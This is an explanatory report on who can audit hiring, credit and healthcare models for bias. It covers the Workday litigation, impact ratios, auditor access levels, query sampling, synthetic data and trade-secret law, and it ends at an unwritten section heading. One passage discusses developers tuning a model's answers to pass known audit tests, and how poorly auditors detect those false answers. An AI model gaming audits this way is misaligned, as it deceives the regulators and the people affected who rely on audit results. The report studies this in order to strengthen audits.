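# Who Can Audit a Model: Fairness Audits, Trade Secrets and Data Protection in Hiring, Credit and Healthcare

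## What a fairness audit needs and who holds it

A fairness audit, or bias audit, tests whether a model's decisions or errors differ between protected groups, which are groups defined by a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, on which the law forbids discrimination. Employers use such models to sort job applicants, lenders to judge borrowers, and hospitals to decide which patients need more care. An auditor needs access to the model or a record of its decisions, along with the protected attributes of the people those decisions were about. Both are often hard to get. The company that built the model may treat it as a trade secret (information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect), and privacy and anti-discrimination rules limit who may collect data on race or health.

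Both problems arise in Mobley v. Workday, a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Workday sells software that employers use to take in and screen job applications. According to the court's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Derek Mobley alleges that he has applied for more than 100 jobs through that software since 2017 and got none of them. Four other plaintiffs over forty describe submitting hundreds of applications and getting almost no interviews. One disputed feature, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job posting with those in an application and gives the employer a grade such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". In May 2025 the court let the plaintiffs notify other applicants aged forty and over and invite them to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday said that 1.1 billion applications were rejected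 through its software in the relevant period. Whether the software disadvantages older people is still unresolved. Law360 (2026) reported that Workday was trying to have claims thrown out in June 2026.

Workday's servers hold the applications, but the company told the court that its contracts forbid it to look at them and that it could not determine applicants' ages. It could see which customers had switched on the AI features and, with a customer's consent, could look up the grade an applicant had received. The court thought Workday could probably access enough data to notify people, since the contracts made an exception for court orders and a graduation year often reveals a person's age. A year later the plaintiffs asked for the applicant data itself and lost. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that on 29 May 2026 a magistrate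 judge found that Workday did not control its customers' data, because it had no legal right to obtain it on demand. The judge also held that attorney-client privilege protected the company's own bias tests. Some of the third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed had told them to get the data from Workday.

### The parties and what each holds

The vendor builds a model and sells or licenses it; the EU's AI Act uses the word "provider" and Colorado's law "developer". The deployer is the employer, lender or hospital that uses the model on people. Besides these two and the person judged, there is the auditor who runs the test and the regulator who enforces the law. In hiring, the material for an audit usually lies scattered among them like this:

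| Party | The model | Records of decisions | Protected attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Code, parameters and training data | Often on its servers, under contracts that restrict its use of them | Seldom, apart from clues such as a graduation year |
| Deployer | Can run it and change settings, seldom sees inside | Owns them | Race and sex, where it asks and applicants answer; age and disability less often |
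| Person judged | Nothing | Own application and its result | Own |
| Auditor | Whatever the vendor grants or a law compels | Whatever the deployer hands over | Whatever the deployer hands over |
| Regulator | Nothing until it asks | Nothing until it asks | Workforce totals, with no applicants in them |

Contracts are a major reason the data an auditor needs is scattered. Under Workday's standard agreement, the customer "owns all right, title and interest to its Customer Content". CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) treats this clause as central to the May ruling and warns employers that they may now have to produce the data themselves under subpoena. Each employer has only its own decisions, perhaps too few to reveal a pattern, and the one company whose servers hold all the decisions may not combine them.

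US employers do have a reason to record race and sex. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job-discrimination law, and three other federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978. Under the guidelines, employers should keep records of how their selection procedures affect applicants by sex and by race or ethnic group (EEOC, 2024). If an employer lacks these records and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labour market, the agencies may infer discrimination from the missing data. The guidelines do not apply to age or disability, so they gave Workday's customers no reason to keep the age data that Mobley's claim depends on.

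The EEOC sees little of this. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the agency receives more than 88,000 complaints a year. Since 1966 it has also required larger private employers to report their staff by race and sex on a form called the EEO-1. The form counts employees, so it can't show how a model treated applicants, but it can still be useful evidence. Workday uses its own tools on its own applicants, and in the May ruling the plaintiffs won only the EEO-1 reports it had filed and similar records for the office that oversees federal contractors.

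That source may disappear, because on 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending the reporting requirement. Two days later it published a draft rule that would abolish the EEO-1 and five related reports (EEOC, 2026). The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that collecting the figures may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Kalpana Kotagal, who cast the dissenting vote, said the change would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The requirement remains in force until the commission adopts a final rule.

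### Disparate impact and the impact ratio

Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that appears neutral, whether or not the harm was intended. The US Supreme Court interpreted employment law to prohibit it in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disqualified Black applicants and employees at a higher rate, and neither was significantly related to job performance.

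Congress wrote a three-step procedure for disparate-impact claims into Title VII in 1991. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies, describes the steps. The claimant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact. The Supreme Court extended disparate-impact liability to age claims in 2005, under a separate statute.

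For the first step, auditors commonly use the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a screening model advances 120 of the men and 63 of the women. The men's rate is 120/400, or 30%, and the women's is 63/300, or 21%. The impact ratio is 0.21/0.30 = 0.70. Under the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of "adverse impact", the guidelines' term for disparate impact. The ratio would have reached 0.80 if nine more women had advanced.

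Now delete the column that records each applicant's sex. All that remains is that 183 of 700 people advanced, and quite different outcomes fit that total:

| Men advanced, of 400 | Women advanced, of 300 | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (30%) | 63 (21%) | 0.70 |
| 105 (26.25%) | 78 (26%) | 0.99 |
| 80 (20%) | 103 (34.3%) | 0.58, with men the disfavoured group |

An auditor who has every decision the model made but no record of applicants' sex cannot tell these three apart without guessing each applicant's sex from a first name or some other clue. The same is true of race, where the clues are weaker, and of health, which is among the "special category" data that EU law protects most strictly.

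Four-fifths is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, while a larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers. In the example, if the model treated men and women alike, a gap of at least nine points would occur by chance about one time in a hundred. If the pool were instead 40 men and 30 women, of whom 12 and 6 advanced, the ratio would be slightly worse, at 0.67, but a gap that wide would occur by chance at least a third of the time. A single small employer with complete records may therefore still learn very little from them.

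An audit can measure the whole selection process or its separate steps. The agencies start with the whole process, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually don't examine the steps. Interviewers who favour women could therefore offset a model that screens women out, and the agencies might never examine the model's own ratio.

The legal basis for this calculation has weakened in the United States. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil-rights enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023), which gave guidance on measuring adverse impact in AI hiring tools, has since disappeared from the agency's website. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional.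 It argued mainly that, because almost any hiring test affects some group more than another, employers who fear liability for unequal results will adjust decisions by race to even them out. In its view, the law should reach only practices that point to a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It did not address age claims.

The EEOC has sent a withdrawal of the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that final action is planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027, and that no final rule had appeared at the time of writing. Other agencies could keep applying the guidelines. An opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel does not bind the courts, and the 1991 procedure is still in the statute, so Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises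 employers to keep monitoring their results. Private plaintiffs such as Mobley can sue regardless of the EEOC's enforcement policy. The impact ratio is also used outside federal law, most visibly in New York City's Local Law 144, which requires employers to publish it for automated hiring tools.

### What the ratio leaves open

A ratio of 0.70 does not show what caused the gap, because different causes can produce the same ratio. Fewer of the women may have had a skill that the job really requires. The model may lower applicants' scores for career breaks, or the employer may have set the cut-off at a point where a slight difference in scores becomes a large difference in who advances.

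Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, use an imaginary insurer to show how test applications can reveal a disparity that only someone with access to the data can explain and correct. After customers complain about high premiums, an auditor submits a set of test applications and finds that people in certain parts of town consistently get higher quotes. The auditor discovers the cause only after looking inside the company's systems. The model relies on old data from a time when those districts had an unusual number of young drivers and so more reported accidents.

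Finding out whether a less discriminatory model was available requires still more information. Suppose an alternative model would advance 116 of the 400 men and 72 of the 300 women, a ratio of 0.83. That is an improvement only if the people it picks do the job about as well. To check, someone has to build the alternative, which requires the vendor's training data or something close to it, and then compare its predictions with the later performance of people who were hired. The employer knows how those people performed, but the vendor often does not. Under the Uniform Guidelines, the employer is responsible for this search and should use whichever of two "substantially equally valid" procedures has the lesser adverse impact.

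The Office of Legal Counsel would require the plaintiff to prove that the alternative is equally effective, including in cost, and to show from the first pleading onwards that the practice itself caused the disparity. At the first pleading, a plaintiff has had no discovery and has not seen the model or anyone else's application. If the courts accept this reading, rejected applicants will need more internal evidence from the vendor and the employer, and sooner.

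### Audits, explanations and internal tests

An explanation tells one person why a model reached its result in their case. One of the 237 women whom the model turned down might learn that her application lacked a skill in the posting. Even if that were accurate and useful to her, she would still not know whether the model advanced men without the skill. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* notes that a plaintiff would often need hiring data on many candidates to prove that an algorithm discriminates. An audit can establish that the model advances women at 0.70 of the men's rate, but this can leave open whether this particular woman should have had an interview.

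An internal test can use the same arithmetic as an audit, but the company chooses the data and decides who learns the result. Amazon found that its résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but it told neither the applicants nor the public. The public learned of the bias a few years later from a Reuters reporter. Workday has said publicly that it tests for bias, and the magistrate judge ruled that saying so did not oblige it to show the results.

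Hiring an outside auditor does not guarantee a thorough audit. Brookings compares two early cases. HireVue, a vendor of video interviews and assessments, hired the auditing firm ORCAA, which read the company's documentation for one assessment and talked to staff and outside stakeholders. ORCAA did not analyse HireVue's data or examine its models, and HireVue then misrepresented the audit in a press release. Pymetrics, which sells game-like assessments, gave researchers from Northeastern University its documentation, data and source code. The researchers examined seven models, some of them picked at random from recent clients, and stress-tested the code with synthetic data. They kept the right to publish, although they did not disclose bias figures for the finished models. Both reviews were called audits, and both concluded that the vendor met the legal standard. The conclusion about Pymetrics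 deserves much more weight because the researchers had enough access to discover if it was false.

### Hiring, lending and healthcare

Who holds the model, the records and the protected attributes differs between hiring, credit and healthcare. Employers mostly buy their tools, and regulators usually step in after a complaint, which a rejected applicant has little basis for making. Banks and other large lenders are subject to supervisory examination, a routine and confidential inspection by their regulator, so an official can ask for the model and the loan files without a complaint. However, lenders never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. Hospitals also buy much of their software, but they hold their patients' records, which often include sex, age and ethnicity, and in many cases they find out what happened to those patients later. A hospital can therefore check whether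 patients whom a model scored as low-risk later fell ill, and whether that happened more often in one group than in another. Employers can rarely do the same, because they don't see how the people they turned away would have done the job.

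## How much of a model an auditor must see

With outcome access, an auditor sees records of past decisions but cannot run the model. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights worked this way in 2021, when it investigated the algorithm that the Dutch tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare allowances. As Zaccour, Binns and Rocher recount in *Access Denied* (2025), the institute had only tables comparing the algorithm's past decisions for men and women. Its findings still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination.

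With query access, also called black-box access, the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs. For example, the auditor can add a two-year career break to an application, leave everything else alone and see whether the result changes. Past records seldom contain two applications that differ only in this way.

Internal access, or white-box access, means the auditor sees the model's code, its parameters (the numbers set by training) or its training data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) reserve "white-box" for full access to the trained model, including the ability to train it further. They class source code, training data and documentation as "outside-the-box" access. A vendor may grant one kind of access and refuse the other, and the training data alone won't reveal how the model behaves, because the same data can produce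 many models that differ in accuracy and fairness (Cen and Alur, 2024, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*).

| Question | Outcome access | Query access | Internal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a gap exist? | Yes, in past decisions, which may also reflect human judgement | Yes, for the inputs tested | Yes, if the auditor can also run the model |
| Which inputs drive it? | Correlations only, and only if the records include the inputs | Yes, for inputs the auditor can vary | Yes, and the training data may explain why |
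| Was a fairer model available? | No | No, unless the company supplies an alternative to test | Often, if the auditor has training data and fresh records to compare models on |

Auditors may receive documentation with any of these levels of access, or on its own. Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues (*Addressing the Regulatory Gap*, 2024) call access to documents without the model or data "process access" and note that outside researchers sometimes get nothing more. ORCAA's review of HireVue relied on documents and interviews. Documents can reveal decisions that are hard to infer from outputs. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of "likes" when ranking posts. This amplified emotional content, and the company did not detect the problem until 2019. An auditor who had read the training objectives could have questioned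 that choice earlier. But documents describe what the developers meant to build, and the finished model may behave differently.

Besides protected attributes, the auditor needs realistic applications to submit and, to compare errors, a record of what later happened to each person. Few auditors have all of this. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that internal teams may see the whole model, while outside researchers can often only query it. It also observes that researchers and users often notice behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

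### What a thousand queries show

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 applications from each group to the screening model from the earlier example, which advances 30% of men and 21% of women. About 300 men and 210 women advance, a gap of 9 percentage points. The 95% margin of error on that gap is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70 / 1,000 + 0.21 × 0.79 / 1,000) ≈ 0.038,

or 3.8 points, so the true gap probably lies between 5.2 and 12.8 points. The auditor can be confident that a gap exists. With 100 applications per group the margin would be 12 points, and the same result could be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many queries, and a margin of one point would take about 14,400 per group.

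The impact ratio, estimated at 0.70, is less certain. Its 95% range runs from about 0.60 to 0.82, which just includes 0.80, the threshold in the federal four-fifths rule of thumb. So 2,000 queries are enough to show that the model favours men, but not quite enough to show that its impact ratio is below that threshold. Doubling the number of queries would lower the top of the range to 0.78.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) tests a model with an audit that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In its example, a regulator allows a credit model a certain gap in approval rates between groups. The auditor submits one profile at a time and recalculates whether the answers so far fit a gap above the limit better than a gap below it. The audit ends when one explanation clearly fits better or the query budget runs out. When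 a model's gap was near the limit, the audit often used up the budget without reaching a verdict. Seeing the model's scores instead of only its decisions saved many queries in some settings but helped little in these close cases.

All of these margins cover only random sampling error and assume that the test applications are a random sample of the people the model will judge. Suppose the model advances 30% of applicants without a career break and 7.5% of those with one, and that 40% of the women who apply and none of the men have had a break. Women then advance at 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 7.5% = 21%, 9 points below men. If the auditor writes test applications in which only 10% of women have had a break, the women's rate rises to almost 28% and the gap shrinks to about 2 points. If the auditor submits matched pairs that differ only in sex, the gap vanishes, because matched pairs test whether the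 model reacts to sex itself, not whether women who apply advance less often. In either case, more queries would narrow the margin but would not bring the estimate closer to the real 9-point gap.

This problem arises in practice under New York City's hiring law, whose rules permit test data when an employer has too few real records. Cen and Alur warn that an auditor can construct such data in several ways, which may give very different results.

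### Auditing with fewer queries

Queries cost money, and companies may limit how many an outsider can make. Several recent methods therefore choose each query for the information it will add. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, train two stand-in models that roughly match every answer the audited model has given so far. One has the largest gap between groups that fits those answers, and the other has the smallest. The auditor then submits the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most, which narrows the range of possible gaps.

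They tried this on a hate-speech detector with a bias they had built in, and on a commercial language model, GPT-4.1-mini, that inferred people's professions from their biographies. They measured the gap between groups in ranking quality, meaning how reliably the model scores true cases above false ones within each group. To get within 0.02 of the true gap, their method needed 144 queries on the first task, while ordinary sampling balanced across groups needed 5,956. On the second task it needed 340 against 1,748. The savings were much smaller when an error of 0.05 was acceptable, with 148 queries against 212 on the biographies. The method also assumes a large pool of texts, about 50,000 in each test, for which the auditor already knows the right answers and each person's group, so it does not help an auditor who lacks protected attributes.

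Answers to an auditor's queries also reveal information about the model, and with enough of them an outsider can build a working copy. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes a method designed to limit this. The auditor submits one person from each group and learns only which of them, if either, the model favours. The auditor uses these comparisons to estimate the gap between the groups and find which features are associated with it. On COMPAS, a dataset from the study of a tool that predicts reoffending, the estimated racial disparity was larger among people with several previous arrests. At the query budgets tested, the answers revealed far less about the model than an audit that tries to reconstruct it. The company would have to agree to answer in this form, and the result still depends on how well the auditor's pool of people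 reflects the population. *P2NIA* (2025) proposes an audit without repeated querying that is designed to protect the audited company's data, whereas earlier privacy methods mostly protected the auditor's queries.

### Are outputs enough?

If a few hundred or a few thousand queries can measure a gap, a vendor can reasonably argue for refusing any further access. Disparate-impact law concerns a model's effects, not the company's intent, and those effects show in the model's outputs. By this argument, an auditor who can test the outputs has all that the law requires, and the internals can stay secret. Google made a similar argument in 2021 when it lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act. It asserted that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, a claim that Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

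Cen and Alur argue that query access should be the legal minimum for any audit, though they do not think it is always sufficient. Their reason is that it provides evidence about the model in use, rather than about the data or procedure behind it. It also exposes little proprietary information, and an auditor can use it before the model affects anyone. The same test works on different vendors' products, even after they change their architecture.

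The best experimental support for the vendor's side comes from Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained neural networks to act as auditors and estimate each gap. They varied the number of queries from 4 to 100, the size of the auditing network, and how much of the classifier it could access. More queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the auditing network was reasonably large. Access to the classifier's internal layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a difference between two averages of the outputs, so the internals add little once the auditor has a good sample of outputs. The classifiers had only five inputs and used synthetic data, but the same reasoning applies to larger models.

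The premise about the law is weaker. Evidence of a model's effects settles only the first step of a disparate-impact case, and the later steps concern business necessity and possible alternatives. Other discrimination claims depend on intent, and Cen and Alur accept that an auditor cannot tell from outputs what the developers intended or whether they followed good practice.

Casper and colleagues argue that examining outputs is not enough. A model can receive far more inputs than anyone could test, so the auditor's choice of queries biases the findings. A system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still reach its decisions in a biased way. When a test does reveal a fault, it gives little indication of which component caused it. With internal access, an auditor can search systematically for inputs that make the model fail, examine what information it represents, and retrain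 it to bring out hidden behaviour.

Much of their evidence concerns rare failures, such as an image altered to fool a classifier or a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. Random testing will usually miss these, but it measures averages well, and a fairness gap across thousands of applicants is an average. Their objection is stronger for small groups, such as older women with a disability, because a sample of 2,000 may include only a handful of them.

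They also warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to suit them. Cen and Alur had listed as an advantage of AI that the answers an auditor gets are guaranteed to match the system's real behaviour. Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could tell genuine answers from false ones. They scored each auditing network by how often it rated a false answer as more suspicious than a genuine one, so guessing scores 0.50. Networks that saw only the classifier's decisions stayed at about 0.50 however many queries they had. With access to the score and all the internal layers, the average rose to about 0.69. Internal access therefore lets an auditor do better than guessing, but the auditor will still make many mistakes. Cryptographic methods can also prove which model gave an answer without revealing the model.

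Even if both premises held, the conclusion about secrecy would need qualifying. Work on copying models shows that query access leaks some information, and companies can give auditors internal access without publishing the model. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could run their analyses remotely without copying the parameters, or work on the company's premises under confidentiality agreements, as financial auditors do. The EU's AI Act already gives regulators a conditional right to source code.

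### Finding out whether a fairer model was possible

A model's outputs are least useful at the last step of a disparate-impact case, when the claimant must identify a less discriminatory alternative. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical claimant who cannot afford to train a model as good as the employer's. She asks for the training data, then for the model itself as a starting point, but the judge refuses both requests on trade-secret grounds. She loses the case even though she has proved that the tool harms her group.

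Cen and colleagues propose a way for an auditor to show that a fairer model of equal quality exists without building it. She trains as few as seven small models on a small sample of the training data, each with a different balance between accuracy and equal selection rates. The best of these models form a curve that shows the lowest prediction error achievable at each size of gap in selection rates. Their formula then predicts where the curve would lie for a model as large as the employer's, trained on as much data. If the employer's model has a much wider gap than the predicted curve shows for the same error, a fairer model of equal quality should exist.

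The claimant needs test data, the small sample of training data, and estimates of the model's size and of the amount of data used to train it. She does not need the code or the parameters. This is much less than full internal access but more than query access, and the defendant has to supply most of it. So far Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on synthetic data, and it covers one measure of fairness and one of accuracy. The formula also gives the claimant only an estimate, and a judge may want to see an actual model.

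Anyone who builds an alternative model needs fresh records to test it on, because if they try enough models, one will look fairer and equally accurate on the existing data by luck alone. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer and Raghavan (2024) find that purely mathematical definitions of a fairer alternative have fundamental problems without data held back from training. They conclude that the legal standard will have to include what counts as a reasonable search. They also find limits on how efficiently a company can search for a fairer model, but consider these limits weak, so a company cannot easily claim that the search is impractical.

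### Incomplete, anonymised and synthetic data

A company may offer an auditor data that it has trimmed or altered to protect privacy. Zaccour and colleagues measured how this affects audit results using two models. One predicted which of 25,835 people released on parole in Georgia would reoffend within three years, and the other predicted which of 221,702 low-income New Yorkers had public health insurance. They trained each model on 70% of the records and audited it for racial disparity on the remaining 30%, repeating the split 100 times to establish a baseline range. Then they degraded the audit data and counted how many of the new estimates still fell within that range. Because both models showed little disparity, they also reassigned people's group labels to create versions with a large disparity.

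| Change to the audit data | Effect on the measured disparity |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,000 records | Wide scatter in both directions |
| Important inputs missing when the auditor runs the model | Large disparities shrink towards zero |
| Values missing only for the disadvantaged group | Large disparities shrink slightly; disparities appear where there were none |
| Random noise added to group totals | Little change, unless the noise is heavy or the sample small |
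| Synthetic records in place of real ones | Disparities shrink or disappear |

Small samples could reverse the finding. When the parole model's true disparity was 7 points against Black people, more than 10% of samples of 1,000 and 25% of samples of 500 suggested that it disadvantaged white people. Missing inputs distorted the estimates most when the model relied on them heavily, but not at all if the company had run the model on complete records and gave the auditor its predictions. An auditor who does not know the full list of inputs cannot tell that any are missing. Even small gaps in one group's records could distort the estimates. When 1% of the values of the five most important inputs were missing for the disadvantaged group, only 72% of estimates stayed within the baseline range.

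Anonymised totals gave much more reliable estimates. Differential privacy adds random noise to published figures so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. A lower value of the parameter ε means more noise. With 1,000 records, estimates were reliable at an ε of about 0.5, which in this design shifts each count by two people on average. With more than 5,000 records, they were reliable even at an ε of 0.05, which shifts each count by about twenty people on average. Such totals suit a public report, but an auditor who has only totals cannot look for the cause of a gap or examine a group that the company left out.

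Synthetic data consists of records that a program generates to resemble real ones. Zaccour and colleagues tried four generators. Fewer than 1% of the estimates they tabulated fell within the baseline range when the real disparity was large, and at most 8% did when it was small. One generator, PrivBayes, made treatment look equal every time, regardless of the real disparity, so an auditor relying on it would have cleared a heavily biased model.

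*Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2025) is more favourable, concluding that synthetic data is good enough for auditing. In its experiments, fairness measures on synthetic data differed from those on the original data by less than 0.1 on average. Whether that is accurate enough depends on the size of the gap being audited. An error of 0.09 would meet this standard and could hide the whole 9-point difference between men and women in the hiring example. Synthetic data may be adequate for trying out an audit procedure, but the evidence does not support using it to conclude that a model is fair.

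Most of these errors make a biased model look fairer than it is. In their summary for general readers, *Meaningful Data Access for Quantitative Algorithm Audits*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) therefore advise taking a worrying result seriously even when the data are imperfect. A reassuring result from the same data deserves less trust. A company that chooses the audit sample can also make the result unrepresentative. The researchers recommend publishing noisy totals as a minimum and giving auditors access to real, complete records inside a secure system, where they can run analyses without taking the data away.

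## Trade secrets and when they give way

A vendor may refuse an auditor this kind of access by arguing that its model is a trade secret. The strength of that argument depends on which part of the model the auditor wants to see and who else would learn about it.

### What counts as a trade secret

EU Directive 2016/943 defines a trade secret as information that meets three conditions. The Court of Justice of the European Union repeats them in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment about credit scoring. The information must be secret, meaning people who normally handle such information do not generally know it and cannot easily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. Whoever lawfully controls it must also have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A combination of well-known components can still be secret if few people know how they fit together.

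The US federal definition, in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, is similar. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily discover it by proper means. Neither law gives the owner a monopoly. A rival may develop the same model independently, or work out the secret by studying a product it lawfully obtained, unless a contract forbids it.

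Applied to a hiring or credit model, these conditions give different answers for different parts:

| Part | Is it secret? | Is it valuable because it is secret? | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (the model's parameters) | Yes, if the vendor keeps them on its own servers | Yes, since a rival could run a copy without paying to train it | Trade secret |
| Features (the inputs the model uses) | Not the fields on an application form, but perhaps an unusual combination of them | Only if rivals would not think of it themselves | Some qualify |
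| Training data | A private collection is, though a general description of it may not be | Yes, if the collection was costly to assemble | The collection often qualifies, a broad summary seldom |
| Bias test results | Until someone publishes them | Doubtful for a single ratio, more plausible for a record of which fixes failed | Disputed |

A vendor may not be able to claim everything on its servers as a trade secret. Some employers, such as Workday's customers, own their job applications and hiring decisions. The vendor may have a contractual duty to keep those records confidential, but that duty does not make them the vendor's trade secrets.

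Test results are the hardest to classify. A rival cannot learn how to build a screening model from an impact ratio of 0.70, but keeping the ratio secret may still be worth a great deal to the vendor, which could lose customers or face a lawsuit if it came out. A recital to the directive mentions harm to a company's "business or financial interests", which on a broad reading covers lost sales. But the directive denies a remedy against a person who discloses a secret to reveal illegal activity, if that person acted to protect the general public interest. A company that wants to keep its bias tests from a plaintiff may do better to rely on attorney-client privilege, as Workday did, because privilege does not depend on commercial value.

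### The case for secrecy

The fullest recent case for secrecy comes from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is suing California over Assembly Bill 2013. The law requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), xAI argues that the quality and uniqueness of training data are central to a model's performance, so developers invest heavily in finding good data. In a motion quoted in Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*, the company says a law that reveals their choices "hands competitors a roadmap". Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports that xAI has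 since added that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what to collect.

A vendor that uses xAI's trade secret argument against a fairness audit has to claim that its model is valuable because it is secret, that an audit would disclose it, that disclosure would endanger that value, and that the public benefit does not justify the loss. xAI is resisting publication, so a vendor that uses the argument to refuse a single auditor is going further than xAI has.

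Secrecy plausibly gives value to a model's weights and to data that was hard to collect, but less plausibly to general facts about a model. The law firm Jones Walker points out that OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries that California requires and did not go to court. They may have had less to lose than xAI, but their example makes it harder to argue that any such summary is ruinous. A hiring vendor also earns money from its contracts with employers and from the software around the model, and a leak would not transfer these to a rival.

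Whether an audit discloses the model depends on the auditor's access. Past decisions alone do not reveal the formula, but enough queries can, especially if the model is simple. Suppose a credit score is a constant plus a weighted sum of 20 inputs:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

This formula has 21 unknown numbers. An auditor who sees exact scores can find all of them by submitting 21 applications, one baseline and 20 that each change a single input. An auditor who sees only "approve" or "refuse" needs many more queries, and a neural network with millions of parameters is far harder to copy. A vendor with a simple model therefore has a reason to offer auditors decisions instead of exact scores. However, a lender that buys the exact scores could run the same 21 queries. Unless its contract forbids this, the formula may already be too easy to discover to count as secret.

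A company does not lose trade secret protection by disclosing a secret to one auditor in confidence. The legal test is whether the information is generally known or readily accessible, and sharing it with one person who has promised to keep it confidential does not make it so. Companies routinely share secrets with employees and contractors in this way, and a confidentiality agreement is evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect the secret. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data, the US Supreme Court likewise said that owners lose their right when they disclose a secret to people who have no obligation to protect it.

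An owner who sues over a stolen trade secret has to show it to the judge, so courts need ways to keep it confidential. Under the EU Trade Secrets Directive, courts hearing these cases must be able to limit access to documents and hearings to a small group and remove the secrets from the published judgment. The group must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers, and everyone in it must keep the secrets confidential even after the case ends. US federal courts can issue protective orders with similar terms in any civil case, including discrimination cases.

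Some risk remains because an auditor may later work for a rival or a hacker may break into the auditor's systems, and each additional auditor increases that risk. Vendors can reduce it by insisting on the remote or on-site access described earlier and by objecting to auditors with ties to a competitor. The risk is a good reason to set conditions like these, but a weak reason to refuse an audit.

In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, first published in the UCLA Law Review in 2019, Katyal (2026) most directly disputes the premise about the public gain. Katyal, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that intellectual property now sometimes prevents civil-rights law from addressing algorithmic discrimination. Because many algorithms are proprietary, the people they may harm cannot examine them. Courts have even denied criminal defendants the source code of software that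 produced evidence against them.

Secrecy can also keep people from realising that they have a complaint. Katyal describes a 2018 charge in which the American Civil Liberties Union alleged that Facebook's tools let employers show job advertisements only to men. The organisation's lawyer said plaintiffs were hard to find because users don't know which advertisements they are not seeing.

Katyal's argument exposes a weakness in the case for secrecy. Nobody can weigh the public gain from an audit against the vendor's loss without some idea of what the audit would find, and often only the vendor can know that. If courts assume that the gain is small until someone proves discrimination, secrecy protects the companies with the most to hide. Katyal's examples show that secrecy obstructs scrutiny, but they don't show how often it hides a violation. They also make a clearer case for giving a court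 or an investigator access to the model than for publishing it.

Katyal expected little help from legislators and looked instead to codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. In the US, the Defend Trade Secrets Act already shields people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This helps employees who have seen evidence of a gap, but those at a company that never tests its model may have none to report.

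### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria judgment

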